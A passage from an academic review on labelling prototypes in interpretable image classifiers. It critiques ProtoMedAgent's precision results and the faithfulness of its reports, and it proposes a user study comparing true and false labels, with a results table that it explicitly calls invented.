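The main measure, precision, is the share of the differences claimed in a report that appear in the computed sets. Suppose the patient's list is {A, B, C} and the prototype's is {B, C, D}, so the true differences are A and D. A report that claims A and E has a precision of one half. ProtoMedAgent reached 91.2 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for a language model fine-tuned on medical text and 46.2 per cent for a standard system that passes the retrieved evidence straight to a language model.

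These figures show that the reports stay close to the record but are weaker evidence about sycophancy. Precision counts only claimed differences, whereas the problem Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe is invented similarities. A broader score that also covers similarities rose from 58.6 to 92.7 per cent. The comparison favours ProtoMedAgent, because it received the computed sets while the other systems had to work out the differences themselves. A direct test would keep the scan and the prototypes fixed, tell the language model that the network had predicted a different diagnosis, and check whether the reasons changed to fit that diagnosis.

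The paper includes a proof that an accepted report contains no unsupported comparisons, but the proof assumes a checker that never makes a mistake. Precision was 91.2 per cent, so almost 9 per cent of the claimed differences were still unsupported.

Even a perfect score would not make the reports faithful to the network. A separate model writes the statements on a ProtoCard from the scan, so they describe the image rather than what the prototype responds to. The system also withholds 22 of 54 cards to protect patients' privacy, but their prototypes still count towards the diagnosis. A report can therefore omit a prototype that determined the diagnosis even if every sentence in it is accurate. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the network's perception is correct, and they name controlled user studies as a critical next step.

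### The case for labels

People put words to a prototype even when it has no label. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants wrote their own labels for image concepts. Some wrote only "person", while others added what the person was doing or that the person was on railway tracks. *ConEx* (2026) collected such descriptions from 58 participants and treated agreement between them as a measure of quality. Two people who look at an unlabelled crown prototype may likewise form different ideas of what it detects, with neither idea written down for anyone to check. The label "red crown" is at least a definite claim that the recolour-and-erase test can refute.

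Labels should also make a large model faster to inspect. Looking at 2,000 prototypes for ten seconds each takes more than five and a half hours, but searching a list of labels for "branch" or "watermark" takes seconds. None of the studies described here timed this. In a study for *Tell me why* (2025), people sorted 50 images per prototype into categories they could name. On average, 86 per cent of a prototype's images fell into one category. One prototype responded to writing in the photographs, such as signatures, which suggests an unwanted bias in the dataset. An automatic label could have pointed to that prototype sooner. Reading does add time to a single decision. Clinicians in the study by Kayser and colleagues needed 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text and 36.0 without any explanation.

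The evidence that names make correction easier is stronger. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommender whose accuracy improved by 20 to 47 per cent when users edited its named concepts. In another study they cite, people who removed misleading concepts from a model did only slightly worse than automatic fine-tuning. The named concepts in these systems are part of the computation, unlike a caption added after training, though such a caption may still help a person find the prototype to remove.

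Users can also correct prototypes without words. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which introduced YoursProtoP, users flagged prototypes that seemed inconsistent and sorted each one's patches into two groups, and the system split the prototype to match.

### A study with false labels

To separate plausible labels from faithful ones, a study needs pairs of labels that fit the picture equally well, with only one true of the model. Suppose the recolour-and-erase test has shown that a cardinal prototype responds to the crown's outline and not to its colour. "Pointed crown" is then the true label and "red crown" the false one, though both describe the bird. A separate group of people should first rate how well each phrase matches the patches, so the researchers can keep only pairs with similar ratings. The main study would then show the same patches and heat maps with the true label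 in a third of trials, the false label in another third and no label in the rest.

In the main task, participants predict the model's behaviour. Each participant studies the prototype, then sees a new bird next to an edited copy and says whether the prototype's score will drop by more than a quarter on the copy. Some edits change the crown's colour and others its shape, mixed so that "yes" is correct half the time. Researchers determine the correct answer by running the network on both images beforehand.

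*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested in two phases whether explanations improve people's predictions, and the same design would work here. The labels must not give away the species. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) used language models in place of human participants and replaced the class names with neutral ones. An "explanation" that only named the predicted class then scored higher than every real method. This result is also a reason to recruit people for the study instead of using language models.

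In a second task, participants decide whether to accept the classifier's answers, half of which are wrong. The study should report accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers separately, as *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does. Here are invented results for both tasks, with a helpfulness rating for comparison.

| Label | Edits predicted correctly (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Helpfulness (1 to 7) |
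|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50 | 4.1 |
| True | 72 | 44 | 5.6 |
| False | 41 | 61 | 5.6 |

People in this example find true and false labels equally helpful, but true labels improve their predictions by 17 points and false ones worsen them by 14. Labels would therefore help on average only if more than about 45 per cent (14/31) of them were true. If true and false labels had led to the same predictions, people would not have been using the words. If both had also led people to accept a larger share of wrong answers, the labels would only have been persuading them.

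In the *ProDG* (2026) study, participants compared prototypes generated from the most strongly activated class names with prototypes generated from random class names, and judged which set better matched the photograph. The random set is a useful control, but participants can make this judgment by looking at the pictures, without learning anything about how the model behaves.

The study would have to be larger than most. In Kim and colleagues' four-way task, individual scores with ProtoPNet had a standard deviation of about 30 points. With 50 people per group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 6 points, and detecting a 5-point difference with 80 per cent probability would take roughly 560 people per group. Giving every participant all three conditions, on different prototypes, would reduce that number because each person's scores would be compared with their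 own. But someone who notices one false label may then distrust the true ones, so the conditions should appear as separate systems, as they did for the clinicians. Participants should be told afterwards that some labels were false.
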